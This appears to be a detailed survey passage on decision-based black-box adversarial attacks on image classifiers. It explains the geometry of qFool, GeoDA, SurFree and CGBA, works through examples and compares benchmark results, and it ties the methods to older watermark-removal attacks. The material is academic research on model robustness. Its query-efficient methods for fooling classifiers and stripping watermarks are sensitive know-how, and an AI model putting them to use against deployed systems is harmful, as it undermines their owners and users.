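where ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace. Reducing n helps only if ρ stays large. A randomly chosen subspace is no use, because ρ falls to about √(n/D) and the gain cancels.

Li and colleagues tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. The first contains coarse noise on a 56 by 56 grid, enlarged to the full image. The second contains only low spatial frequencies. For the third, they computed gradients on five other networks and kept the main directions in which those gradients varied. They report a ρ of 0.5 and a cosine of around 0.06, although the formula gives closer to 0.04. With either cosine, the estimate is at least twice as accurate for the same number of queries.

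Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful when the mean squared change fell below 0.001, or about 8 grey levels per value. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had succeeded on 16% of the pairs and the three QEBA variants on 36% to 42%. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 84% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 96% to 98% for the QEBA variants. The variant that needed five other networks did no better than the two simple ones. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best directions in such a large space.

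### Searching from the source along the normal

If the boundary is flat, stepping out and searching back is unnecessary. A flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, and the boundary point nearest the source lies in that direction from the source. The attacker can therefore estimate the normal at any boundary point and search along it from the source. In the two-dimensional example, an exact estimate at (4, 3) leads to the optimum at (0, 3) in one round.

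Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, built qFool on this idea. The attacker adds random noise to the source until the label changes, then finds a boundary point by binary search. It estimates the normal there with signed probes, as in HopSkipJumpAttack, and adjusts the probes' length each round to keep the labels evenly split. Then it searches from the source in the estimated direction. The next estimate starts from the boundary point it finds, and should be better because the boundary between the two points is shorter and so closer to flat.

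GeoDA searches along the same path, and Rahmati and colleagues treat qFool as a special case of GeoDA. They extend the method to other distances, such as l∞, where the ray follows the signs of the estimated normal. They also prove that the l2 version converges to the smallest adversarial change if the normals are exact and the boundary's curvature is bounded.

One disadvantage of the normal ray is that the attacker does not know in advance where, or even whether, it becomes adversarial. A radial search always starts with an adversarial endpoint, but on a normal ray the attacker must first move outwards until the label changes. In a targeted attack, the ray may never reach the target class. Liu and colleagues avoid the normal ray in targeted attacks because the source and an image of the target class are usually so far apart that the boundary between them cannot be treated as flat. Their targeted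 version takes a small step along the estimated normal and then does a radial search back towards the source. Reza and colleagues add that even untargeted qFool and GeoDA become less effective when the boundary curves enough.

The other disadvantage is that the result depends entirely on the latest estimate. On a flat boundary, if the estimate is off by an angle β, the search ends at the minimum distance divided by cos β. The 17-degree error from the three probes above increases the distance only from 3 to 3.13. If cos β were 0.02, the distance would be 50 times the minimum. This can still improve on the random noise that an untargeted attack starts from, since a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the normal.

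A radial search makes more use of old estimates than a search along normal rays. Moving a point straight towards the source does not change its direction from the source, so after several rounds that direction is a weighted sum of the starting direction and every estimate. Random errors in different rounds partly cancel. An attacker using normal rays can get a similar benefit by storing and combining its earlier estimates, as Rahmati and colleagues suggest. Otherwise it should use most of its queries on the last estimate. In practice, qFool does this by adding probes to a round until the distance stops improving fast enough. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 10,000 queries, it ran two to four rounds and used the most queries in the last.

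An attack with few rounds also runs faster, because the probes within a round do not depend on each other and the attacker can send them all at once. In the same tests, the Boundary Attack needed about 500 rounds.

### How the two paths compare

On 50 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, with at most 10,000 queries, qFool's median squared change corresponds to an l2 distance of about 3.9, compared with 13.2 for the Boundary Attack. Restricting the probes to low frequencies reduced qFool's distance to 2.5. In targeted attacks, qFool did better than the Boundary Attack with few queries, but the Boundary Attack caught up at 100,000. Liu and colleagues also gave two examples of changing the top label from Google's vision service, using 1,500 queries for a dog and 500 for a flag. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, points out that qFool's overall success rate is not reported.

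Rahmati and colleagues compared both paths on 350 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The table lists their median l2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Rounds in 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 800 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | 3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 42 |
| GeoDA, all dimensions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 14 |
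| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 14 |

GeoDA did best at every budget, but its lead over HopSkipJumpAttack is smaller than the difference between the two papers' results for HopSkipJumpAttack. Chen and colleagues measured 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 for the same three budgets, also on ResNet-50, which would beat GeoDA's full-dimensional version each time. The images differed, and the starting points may have too. The low-frequency version's lead at 1,000 queries is more convincing, although much of that lead comes from the choice of probes.

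GeoDA can also try to change as few of an image's values as possible. With 2,000 queries, it fooled the network on 90% of images by changing a median of 3% of the values.

The normal ray looks less effective in an independent test. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) ran several attacks against a ResNet-18 on 350 ImageNet images, starting all of them from the same adversarial points. After 1,000 queries, GeoDA had reached a distance of 10 or less on 52% of the images, compared with 46% for QEBA and 23% for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 10,000 queries, GeoDA had the largest mean distance of the three, at 4.63, compared with 2.09 for QEBA and 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that starts with 10 probes instead of 100. Maho and colleagues were presenting a competing attack, but they had no obvious reason to favour one of these three.

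QEBA and GeoDA both used low-frequency probes in this test, so the probes do not explain why QEBA ended up ahead. The normal ray may gain distance quickly at first but do worse later because it depends on a single noisy estimate. Curvature could produce the same pattern, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

Maho and colleagues plotted the attacker's best distance against the number of queries. The curves for all three attacks had long flat stretches, where the attacker was only probing.

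### The same idea in attacks on watermarks

Most of this method is older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. A digital watermark is an invisible mark in an image, and a watermark detector is a classifier that labels images as marked or unmarked. Someone who can only query the detector and wants to remove the mark with as little damage as possible faces the same problem as a decision-based attacker. Maho and colleagues trace the main ingredients to work on watermark attacks that began in 1997: a binary search to reach the boundary, an estimate of the gradient there, and a restriction to fewer dimensions. They describe HopSkipJumpAttack as very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which was designed to use only the detector's yes or no (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006, *The blind Newton sensitivity attack*).

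Attacks use this search in different ways, which affects the number of queries. *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice* (Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues, 2007) gives full pseudocode for a gradient version. The attacker starts with a direction that removes the mark and uses binary search to measure how far along it the mark disappears. It then changes one component of the direction by 0.001, measures the distance again, and repeats this for every component. The differences give the gradient of the distance, which the attacker follows to reduce it.

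Each measurement in the watermark attack is a complete binary search to a precision of 10⁻⁸, which takes at least 27 queries from an interval of length 1. One gradient therefore takes at least 55,000 queries for the 2,048-sample signals used in the tests, and would take about 4 million for a 224 by 224 colour image. HopSkipJumpAttack can get a rough estimate of the gradient from 100 probes because it checks only which side of the boundary each probe is on, which takes one query. The watermark attack is closer to Opt in that both measure distances along rays.

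Barni and colleagues' implementation converged in one round on all four detectors they attacked. At least one of these detectors, which compares a simple correlation with a threshold, has a flat boundary, so one accurate estimate of the normal is enough. The latest paper that Maho and colleagues cite from this line of work, published in 2007, stopped estimating gradients and used random directions, as the Boundary Attack did a decade later.

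## Why search along a semicircle, and how does the search on the angle work?

SurFree, which Maho and colleagues introduced in 2020, also doesn't estimate the normal. They wanted to avoid the stretches in which an attack spends queries on probes and the distance doesn't fall. An attack that sends fewer probes gets worse estimates and gains less from each step, but it can take steps more often. SurFree sends no probes, and nearly every query is a candidate that would shorten the distance if it turned out to be adversarial.

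To choose its candidates, the attacker picks a random direction v perpendicular to the line from the source to the boundary point x_b, and considers only the plane that contains the source, x_b and v. It searches that plane along a semicircle whose diameter joins the source and x_b.

### The right angle

Suppose the boundary is flat, so it cuts the plane in a straight line through x_b. The attacker knows this point on the line but not how the line is tilted.

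The point p on this line nearest to the source x_s is the foot of the perpendicular from x_s, so x_s, p and x_b form a triangle with a right angle at p. By Thales's theorem, p therefore lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x_s to x_b, whatever the tilt of the boundary. The attacker still has to find p, but it only has to search the circle instead of the whole plane.

In the same picture, a binary search will find p. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, and here the boundary crosses it at x_b and p. On the semicircle that contains p, the arc from x_b to p lies on the adversarial side of the boundary, and the arc from p to the source lies on the source's side. The label therefore changes exactly once between x_b and the source, at p, which is the boundary point in the plane nearest to the source.

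Reza and colleagues use this right angle to justify the path, as does Sun (2025) in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*. Maho and colleagues instead derive the path by asking which candidates are most likely to be adversarial.

### The most promising candidate for a given gain

Let u be the direction from the source to x_b, with length 1. Any candidate in the plane can be written as

z = x_s + (1 − α) r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v),

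where θ is the angle between the candidate's direction and u, and α is the share of the distance that the candidate would save. With α = 0.1 and r = 10, for example, the candidate is at distance 9.

Let ψ be the angle between u and the boundary's normal as it appears in this plane. (If the plane does not contain the true normal, this is the normal's projection onto the plane.) The candidate is adversarial if it lies on the far side of the line through x_b. For positive θ, this condition works out to

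tan ψ ≥ (1 − (1 − α) cos θ) / ((1 − α) sin θ).

The left side depends only on the boundary, which the attacker cannot see. The right side depends only on α and θ, which the attacker chooses. Maho and colleagues call this separation a surprise, and it makes the rest easy. For any saving α, the best angle is the one that makes the right side smallest, because the candidate is then adversarial for the widest range of tilts. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

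cos θ = 1 − α.

A candidate at angle θ should therefore be at distance r cos θ from the source. The candidate is x_b at θ = 0° and the source at θ = 90°, and the points in between form the semicircle.

With this choice, the right side of the condition simplifies to tan θ. A point on the semicircle is adversarial exactly when θ is at most ψ, which again proves that the label changes only once. The search ends at θ = ψ, where the distance is r cos ψ. If ψ is negative, the same holds on the other half of the circle.

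The two arguments are closely related. All candidates with the same saving α lie on a smaller circle around the source. As the boundary line through x_b tilts towards the source, it first touches this circle as a tangent, which is perpendicular to the radius at that point. The most promising candidate is therefore the one where the lines to the source and to x_b meet at a right angle.

The condition also shows how poorly chosen a random walk's steps can be. With Foolbox's starting values, the Boundary Attack moves 1% of r sideways and 1% of r inwards. Then θ = 0.01 radians, α = 0.01 and the right side is about 1.015, so the proposal succeeds only if ψ in the chosen plane is at least 45 degrees. The point on the semicircle that reduces the distance by the same 1% needs a ψ of only 8 degrees, but it lies much farther to the side, at about 14% of r. The step sizes that Brunner and colleagues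 chose for small query budgets, 5% sideways and 0.2% inwards, happen to land almost on the semicircle. They need a ψ of 3.7 degrees, and the smallest ψ that allows a 0.2% reduction is 3.6 degrees.

Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the source than x_b is. Reza and colleagues point out that any new adversarial point found there is therefore an improvement, whatever the shape of the boundary.

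### A worked example

In the running example at twice its size, the source is at (0, 0), everything above height 6 is adversarial, and the boundary point is (8, 6), so r = 10. The cosine of ψ is 6/10, so ψ is 53.13 degrees. The semicircle has its centre at (4, 3) and a radius of 5. It starts at (8, 6), rises above the boundary, crosses it again at (0, 6) and ends at the source.

The attacker knows only that the point at 0 degrees is adversarial and the point at 90 degrees is not. It queries the point at 45 degrees, which is (1, 7), at distance 10 cos 45° = 7.07. This point is above the boundary, so it is adversarial, and the crossing must be between 45 and 90 degrees. The search continues as follows.

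| Query | Angle | Distance from source | Height | Adversarial? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.00° | 7.07 | 7.00 | yes | 45.00° to 90.00° |
| 2 | 67.50° | 3.83 | 3.71 | no | 45.00° to 67.50° |
| 3 | 56.25° | 5.56 | 5.55 | no | 45.00° to 56.25° |
| 4 | 50.63° | 6.34 | 6.34 | yes | 50.63° to 56.25° |
| 5 | 53.44° | 5.96 | 5.96 | no | 50.63° to 53.44° |
| 6 | 52.03° | 6.15 | 6.15 | yes | 52.03° to 53.44° |
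| 7 | 52.73° | 6.06 | 6.05 | yes | 52.73° to 53.44° |
| 8 | 53.09° | 6.01 | 6.01 | yes | 53.09° to 53.44° |

The ninth and tenth queries, at 53.26 and 53.17 degrees, are not adversarial. After ten queries, the interval is less than a tenth of a degree wide, and the attacker has a point at distance 6.006, compared with a minimum of 6. The first query alone reduced the distance by 29%.

In the smaller version of this example, HopSkipJumpAttack's first step with the exact normal brought the distance down to 3.35. At twice the size, the step has length 10 and brings the distance down to √45, or about 6.71. The step would have to be about 170 long to match the 6.006 that the semicircular search reaches.

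This example compares only the two paths, not full attacks, and its semicircle lies in a plane that contains the true normal. A random plane almost never contains the normal, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, its ψ is usually far smaller than 53 degrees. SurFree therefore has to try many planes, and much of its algorithm serves to avoid wasting queries on poor ones.

### SurFree step by step

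The attacker starts an untargeted attack from a noisy version of the source and uses a radial search to find the first boundary point. The attacker then repeats the following steps.

The attacker draws a random direction and subtracts the parts that point along u or any of the last 100 directions it used. It then scales the remainder to length 1 to get v. On a flat boundary, the subtracted parts would not help, because once the attacker has found the nearest boundary point in one plane, moving in that plane cannot bring it any closer. The subtraction changes very little in large images, where random directions are already almost perpendicular. For a direction drawn evenly from all 150,528 dimensions, u and the 100 earlier directions account for about 0.07% of its squared length on average, compared with 13% for an MNIST image, which has 784 dimensions.

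The attacker does not know the sign of ψ, so it must next find out on which side of u the boundary comes closer. A full search on the wrong half of the circle would use up all its queries and return x_b. SurFree instead tests a few angles, starting with the largest and alternating between the two sides. At the beginning of the attack, it tests 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees. The largest angles come first because the label changes only once. If the point at 30 degrees is adversarial, so are the points at all smaller positive angles, and the attacker does not need to test them.

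The attacker stops at the first adversarial point, then refines the angle by binary search between that angle and the next larger one on the list. For example, if the point at 20 degrees is the first success, the attacker searches between 20 and 30 degrees. The search halves the interval at most ten times, stopping early if the interval becomes shorter than 1% of the current distance.

If all six points fail, the attacker abandons the direction and draws a new one. On a flat boundary, six failures mean that ψ is between −10 and 10 degrees, so the attacker misses a reduction of at most 1 − cos 10°, or 1.5%, of the distance.

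The attacker multiplies the largest test angle by 0.98 after each abandoned direction and divides it by 0.98 after each success. Halving the angle takes 35 more failures than successes. Since a failure and a success cancel out, the angle drifts towards the value at which about half of the directions succeed. On a flat boundary, a direction succeeds if the magnitude of ψ is at least a third of the largest test angle, so SurFree keeps this angle near three times the typical magnitude of ψ without measuring ψ. Maho and colleagues found that the rate of change made no significant difference as long as it was above zero. They also found that a finer list of test angles did not help, because the binary search refines the angle anyway.

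When ψ is large, the upper limit on the angle prevents the attacker from reducing the distance as far as possible. In the worked example, the first test, at 30 degrees, would succeed. According to the published pseudo-code, the attacker then searches between 30 and 40 degrees. Every point there is adversarial, so the search ends just short of 40 degrees, at a distance of 7.66 instead of 6. The attacker can't get the rest of the gain in that plane until the direction drops off the list of the last 100. Such large angles occur mainly at the start, when the line to a noisy image is hardly better aligned with the normal than a random direction is.

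To choose a direction, the attacker draws random values for the lower-frequency half of the coefficients of a cosine transform, computed on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels as in JPEG compression. The attacker makes these values larger where the source image has strong coefficients. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the mean distance was 10.2 with these directions and 17.2 with random pixel values.

### What happens over many directions

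On a flat boundary, an exact search in one plane multiplies the distance by cos ψ for that plane. After searches in several perpendicular directions the distance is

r · cos ψ₁ · cos ψ₂ · cos ψ₃ · …

Maho and colleagues prove that after searches in D − 1 mutually perpendicular directions, this product equals the distance to the nearest boundary point overall. Each search turns the line from the source a little further towards the normal, and after the last search the two are aligned.

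The guarantee has little practical value for large images. A 224 by 224 colour image would need 150,527 directions, each requiring at least one query, and SurFree's published tests stop at 10,000 queries, so the early gains matter much more than the final limit. The best order would start with the directions in which ψ is largest, but an attacker needs to know something about the normal to find them.

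If the boundary is smooth and convex instead of flat, one pass through the directions is not enough. Repeated passes still lead to a local minimum, because the method then amounts to coordinate descent, which minimises a function along one direction at a time. Maho and colleagues cite a theoretical result that random coordinate descent converges, on average, at essentially the worst-case rate of ordinary gradient descent. They also note that estimating a gradient takes more queries when only labels are available, and they leave the comparison between the two approaches to experiments.

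### Correcting for a bent boundary

When the boundary is curved, the point where the semicircle crosses it is generally not the nearest boundary point in the plane. SurFree has an optional step that tries to correct for this. The idea comes from *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information* (Earl, 2007), which describes an attack built for a contest in breaking a watermarking system. The attack follows the edge of the detection region instead of estimating the gradient normal to it, so the edge does not need to be nearly flat. It also scales its search directions by a model of what people notice, as SurFree does by imitating the content of the source.

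In SurFree's version, the attacker already has two boundary points in the plane: x_b at angle 0 and distance r, and the new point at angle θ* and distance r cos θ*. It finds a third by a radial search at the angle θ*/2 and calls its distance δ. It then fits a parabola to the three distances as a function of the angle. The lowest point of the parabola is at

θ̂ = (θ*/4) · (4δ − r(cos θ* + 3)) / (2δ − r(cos θ* + 1)).

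A last radial search at θ̂ gives a fourth boundary point, and the attacker keeps the closest of those it has found.

This step gains nothing on a flat boundary. In the worked example, θ* is 53.13 degrees, and the boundary at half that angle is at δ = 6.71. The formula then gives 47.1 degrees, where the boundary is at distance 6.03, slightly farther than the 6 the attacker already had. The fit is slightly off because the distance to a straight line does not follow a parabola exactly.

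Maho and colleagues tested the option on 100 MNIST images with a small convolutional network. It sometimes shortened the distance substantially, depending on the direction, but it required two extra binary searches each time and slowed the attack overall. It also made the outcome less predictable when they attacked one image 20 times. They also tried leaving out the binary search on the angle and keeping the first adversarial point from the list of test angles. This used fewer queries and was competitive at the beginning, but it fell behind later. The version with the binary search and without the parabola gave the best balance. Maho and colleagues conclude that treating the boundary as flat is accurate enough for a rapid early decrease in distance. Their evidence comes from small greyscale images and at most 1,000 queries.

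### Results on ImageNet

The main test is the ResNet-18 comparison on 350 images in which GeoDA did worse than QEBA and HopSkipJumpAttack. The table lists the share of images on which each attack came within a given distance of the source. Distances of 30, 10 and 5 correspond to about 20, 6.6 and 3.3 grey levels per value.

| Distance at most | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
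|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| | 1,000 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| | 2,000 | 98% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| | 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| | 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 5 | 500 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| | 1,000 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| | 2,000 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

SurFree had the highest success rate in every row, but its lead was large only at 500 queries. At 1,000 queries and a distance of 5, it was one percentage point ahead of QEBA, a difference of three or four images out of 350.

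*Back in Black* states that SurFree can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. Whether that is true depends on the distance one accepts. Within 500 queries, SurFree reached a distance of 30 on nine images in ten, but a distance of 5 on fewer than one in four.

SurFree's lead over the attacks that estimate the normal shrinks as the number of queries grows. Its advantage in mean distance was clearest up to about 750 queries, and QEBA was ahead from around 3,750. At 10,000 queries, SurFree's mean distance was 2.72, behind QEBA's 2.09 but ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA. Estimating the normal well takes many queries, but the attacker can use the estimate to move in thousands of dimensions at once, while SurFree improves one direction at a time.

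Some of the early lead also comes from the choice of random directions. QEBA and GeoDA drew their probes from a cosine transform of the whole image, while SurFree used the transform on small blocks. When Maho and colleagues gave SurFree the whole-image transform, it still led at first, but only for about 800 queries. On MNIST, where all the attacks worked directly on pixels, SurFree led for about 5,000 queries. The MNIST result is better evidence for the search itself, although the images are much smaller.

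Results varied a great deal between images. Maho and colleagues show three examples that were easy, medium and hard for SurFree. On the easy one, a chickadee, SurFree was at a distance of 2.6 after 100 queries, while GeoDA was at 18.9 and QEBA at 60.6. On the medium one, a king penguin, SurFree was slightly ahead after 100 queries, but after 1,000 it was at 5.4 and the other two were at 2.6. On the hard one, a warthog, SurFree and QEBA were nearly level after 1,000 queries, at 13.5 and 13.6. They also noticed that QEBA's adversarial image often kept the label of its random starting point, which sometimes left it in a local minimum far from the best solution.

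The attacks rank differently by running time. For 1,000 queries on one image, HopSkipJumpAttack took 4.1 seconds, SurFree 7.8, GeoDA 9.6 and QEBA 9.8. Most of SurFree's queries depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the attacker cannot send them in large batches as it can with probes.

A later test by Reza and colleagues, on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, partly confirms these results. After 1,000 queries, SurFree's median distance was 8.44, well below HopSkipJumpAttack's 13.42 but about the same as GeoDA's 8.41. After 10,000 queries, SurFree was ahead of both, at 1.58 compared with 2.49 and 2.71. On a VGG-16, GeoDA was also slightly ahead after 1,000 queries (5.74 against 6.01) and SurFree was ahead after 10,000 (1.24 against 1.98). The test did not include QEBA, the only attack that had overtaken SurFree before.

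Both of these tests were untargeted. Maho and colleagues mention that a targeted attack could start from an image of the target class, but they report no targeted results. Reza and colleagues list SurFree as an untargeted attack only.

Reza and colleagues also dispute the premise that an attack saves queries by not estimating the normal. Their own attack, CGBA, still searches along a semicircle but estimates the normal first. According to Sun, the two attacks differ in how they choose the search plane, with SurFree picking it at random and CGBA picking one that contains the estimated normal.

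## What does an estimate of the boundary's normal add to the semicircular search?

An estimate of the normal lets the attacker choose a better plane than a random one, but each estimate takes dozens of queries. CGBA (Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack), which Reza and colleagues presented in 2023, searches the semicircle in the plane that contains the source, the boundary point and the estimated normal.

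### One round of CGBA

In an untargeted attack, the attacker moves away from the source in a random direction until the label changes, which gives the first boundary point x_b. In round t, the attacker sends 30√t signed probes around x_b and uses them to estimate the normal with the formula used in GeoDA (Rahmati et al.).

Let u be the direction from the source to x_b, as before. The attacker removes the part of the estimate that points along u and scales the rest to length 1, which gives a direction v. The candidates are the points of SurFree's semicircle,

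x_s + r cos θ (cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

Reza and colleagues write the direction in brackets as a weighted sum of u and the estimated normal, with a weight that depends on θ, but the points are the same. The attacker also uses the estimate to choose which half of the circle to search, so CGBA doesn't need to alternate tests between the two sides as SurFree does.

The attacker first tries θ = 45 degrees. If that point is adversarial, it tries 67.5 degrees, then 78.75, each time halving the remaining angle to 90 degrees, until a point is not adversarial. This eventually happens because the semicircle ends at the source, and points close to the source share its label. The attacker therefore always gets the adversarial and non-adversarial endpoints that a binary search needs, which a ray along the normal does not guarantee.

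The binary search runs between x_b and the first non-adversarial point. To find the midpoint, the attacker adds the unit vectors from the source towards the two ends and scales the sum to length 1, which gives the direction that halves the angle between them. The attacker then queries the point on the semicircle in that direction and continues halving until the two ends are at most 0.0001 apart.

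In the example from the previous section, with the boundary at height 6 and x_b at (8, 6), the point at 45 degrees is adversarial and the one at 67.5 degrees is not. The search then tries 33.75, 50.63, 59.06, 54.84 and 52.73 degrees as it converges to 53.13 degrees, where the distance is 6.

On a flat boundary, the attacker learns nothing from the query at 33.75 degrees, because the point at 45 degrees was already adversarial. The attacker sends it only because the published pseudo-code restarts the binary search from x_b. Restarting from 45 degrees would save one or two queries. It would also be safer on an irregular boundary, where the point at 33.75 degrees might not be adversarial. In that case, a search restarted from x_b would close in on a smaller angle and return a point farther from the source than the one at 45 degrees.

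Two points on the semicircle whose directions differ by a small angle Δ (in radians) are about r·Δ apart. Starting from an interval of 45 degrees, the search therefore needs 17 halvings at r = 10 and 13 at r = 1 to reduce the gap to 0.0001. The probes have a standard deviation of 0.0002 in each value, so in the full image space a probe typically moves 0.0002 towards or away from the boundary. This is larger than the final gap, so probes from the new boundary point still land on both sides.

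CGBA uses 30√t probes in round t and about 18 search queries per round, so it completes about 11 rounds in its first 1,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100√t probes in round t and completes about five rounds in the same number of queries.

### Which errors the semicircle repairs

Reza and colleagues argue that a semicircular search makes up for an inaccurate normal. If the estimate is off, a straight-line search along it from the source misses the nearest boundary point, while the semicircular search still finds the nearest one in the plane it searches. This is true when the boundary is flat, but the plane depends on the estimate. A short calculation shows which errors in the estimate matter.

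Split the true normal n into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it:

n = cos ψ · u + sin ψ · w,

where w has length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between v and w, that is, between the perpendicular parts of the estimated and the true normal. The attacker's plane cuts the flat boundary in a straight line. The part of n that lies in the plane is cos ψ · u + c sin ψ · v, so the line's own normal makes an angle with u whose tangent is c·tan ψ. The semicircular search ends at exactly that angle, at the distance

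r / √(1 + c² tan² ψ).

If c is 1, this equals r cos ψ, the smallest possible distance. If c is 0, the distance stays at r.

The formula depends on the estimate only through c. An error within the plane of u and n changes the estimate's angle to u but not v, so it doesn't affect where the search ends. In the example, an estimate that is 40 degrees off in this plane still leads the semicircular search to the minimum of 6, as long as the estimate stays on the correct side of u. With the same estimate, a search along the normal ray would end at 6/cos 40°, or 7.83.

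An error out of that plane does increase the distance, and in thousands of dimensions nearly all random error lies out of the plane. The table gives the result for r = 10 and a boundary at distance 6, where tan ψ is 4/3. The normal-ray results are for an error entirely perpendicular to both u and n.

| c | Semicircle ends at | Normal ray ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 6.40 | 6.43 |
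| 0.6 | 7.81 | 8.77 |
| 0.3 | 9.28 | 16.40 |
| 0.1 | 9.91 | 48.13 |

With c = 0.3, the semicircle reduces the distance by only 0.72 units, compared with the 4 that a perfect plane would give. The normal ray ends at 16.4, beyond the starting distance of 10, whereas the semicircular search can't end farther away than it began. On a flat boundary, a normal-ray search brings the point closer only if the estimate is better aligned with the true normal than the current direction u is. This gets harder as the attack proceeds, because u improves.

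In terms of the angle, a round changes cos² ψ to

cos² ψ + c² sin² ψ.

The attacker keeps its existing alignment and adds a fraction c² of the missing alignment. If the estimate is so poor that v points away from w, the crossing lies on the other half of the circle. The search then returns x_b, so the round's queries bring no improvement. This becomes more likely near the end of an attack, when ψ is small and only a small part of the normal is perpendicular to u.

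The calculation may explain a measurement that puzzled Sun. After each of CGBA's estimates on CIFAR-10, Sun sent another 100 probes within the search plane and computed a second normal from them. In two dimensions, 100 probes are enough for an accurate estimate. Over 20 rounds on 100 pairs of images, the two estimates differed by about 40 degrees at CGBA's standard setting, which starts with 30 probes. The difference rose to 48 degrees when CGBA started with 10 probes and fell to 38 when it started with 40.

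Sun concluded that the estimated normal is barely usable as a normal within the plane, yet CGBA reduces the distance efficiently, perhaps because the estimate still points towards a large adversarial region. On a flat boundary, the attack does not need an accurate normal within the plane. In the table's row for c = 0.3, the estimate is at 77 degrees to u, while the nearest boundary point in the plane is at 22 degrees. This 55-degree error within the plane is larger than any that Sun measured. The semicircular search removes all of it, but the attack cannot correct a poor choice of plane.

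### Untargeted results on ImageNet

Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of four networks. Three are convolutional, and the fourth is a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All attacks used the same random starting points. The table lists median l2 distances and includes the Triangle Attack, a 2022 method that builds its candidates from triangles.

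| Network | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | Triangle Attack | SurFree | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 13.42 | 8.41 | 6.26 | 8.44 | 6.03 |
| | 5,000 | 3.76 | 3.54 | 5.39 | 2.65 | 1.44 |
| | 20,000 | 1.79 | 2.20 | 4.73 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| VGG-16 | 1,000 | 8.58 | 5.74 | 7.42 | 6.01 | 3.99 |
| | 5,000 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 4.95 | 1.96 | 1.08 |
| | 20,000 | 1.29 | 1.63 | 4.20 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
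| ResNet-101 | 1,000 | 16.12 | 8.85 | 7.83 | 10.47 | 7.89 |
| | 5,000 | 4.17 | 3.83 | 5.89 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| | 20,000 | 1.77 | 2.22 | 4.87 | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| ViT | 1,000 | 26.41 | 15.39 | 8.86 | 14.96 | 10.62 |
| | 5,000 | 5.87 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 4.11 | 1.83 |
| | 20,000 | 2.74 | 3.38 | 5.65 | 1.61 | 0.78 |

On ResNet-50, CGBA's median was 29% below SurFree's after 1,000 queries and 39% below it after 20,000. CGBA's median was 1.44 after 5,000 queries, while SurFree's was still 1.58 after 10,000 and HopSkipJumpAttack's was 1.79 after 20,000. CGBA's lead was largest on the ViT, where its median was less than half of SurFree's from 5,000 queries on.

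After 1,000 queries, the Triangle Attack had a smaller median than CGBA on the ViT and a marginally smaller one on ResNet-101, although it hardly improved after that. CGBA-H, a variant designed for targeted attacks, beat the Triangle Attack in both cases.

Results vary as much between single images as between networks. For one photograph of a sea urchin, CGBA reached a distance of 3.9 after 1,000 queries on VGG-16, 7.9 on ResNet-50 and 14.4 on the ViT. ResNet-50 classified the altered image as a rock crab, and the other two networks classified it as a lionfish.

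A later test by other researchers was less favourable to CGBA. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with HopSkipJumpAttack by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. On ResNet-50, CGBA was ahead after 1,000 queries (0.68 against 0.55) but behind after 5,000 (0.82 against 0.86). The order also reversed by 2,500 queries on two other convolutional networks. On a ViT, CGBA stayed ahead, with 0.98 against 0.88 after 5,000 queries.

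Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since two changes of equal l2 length can look quite different, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. In the 2023 test, CGBA's median distance after 5,000 queries was 1.44, which is less than one grey level per value. A change that small should leave the similarity close to 1. Either a minority of images with large changes lowered the average, or the two groups ran the attack under different conditions. Khine and colleagues were also presenting a competing attack, which runs CGBA's semicircular search inside the compressed representation of an autoencoder.

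### How much comes from the smaller search space

The attacks in the 2023 test searched spaces of different sizes. Reza and colleagues drew CGBA's probes only from low frequencies, with a reduction factor of 4. A factor f keeps 1/f² of the values, so CGBA searched 9,408 dimensions instead of 150,528. GeoDA searched about 5,600. HopSkipJumpAttack searched all 150,528, although QEBA had shown in 2020 that low-frequency probes improve it considerably. CGBA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet therefore reflects the choice of probes as well as the search path.

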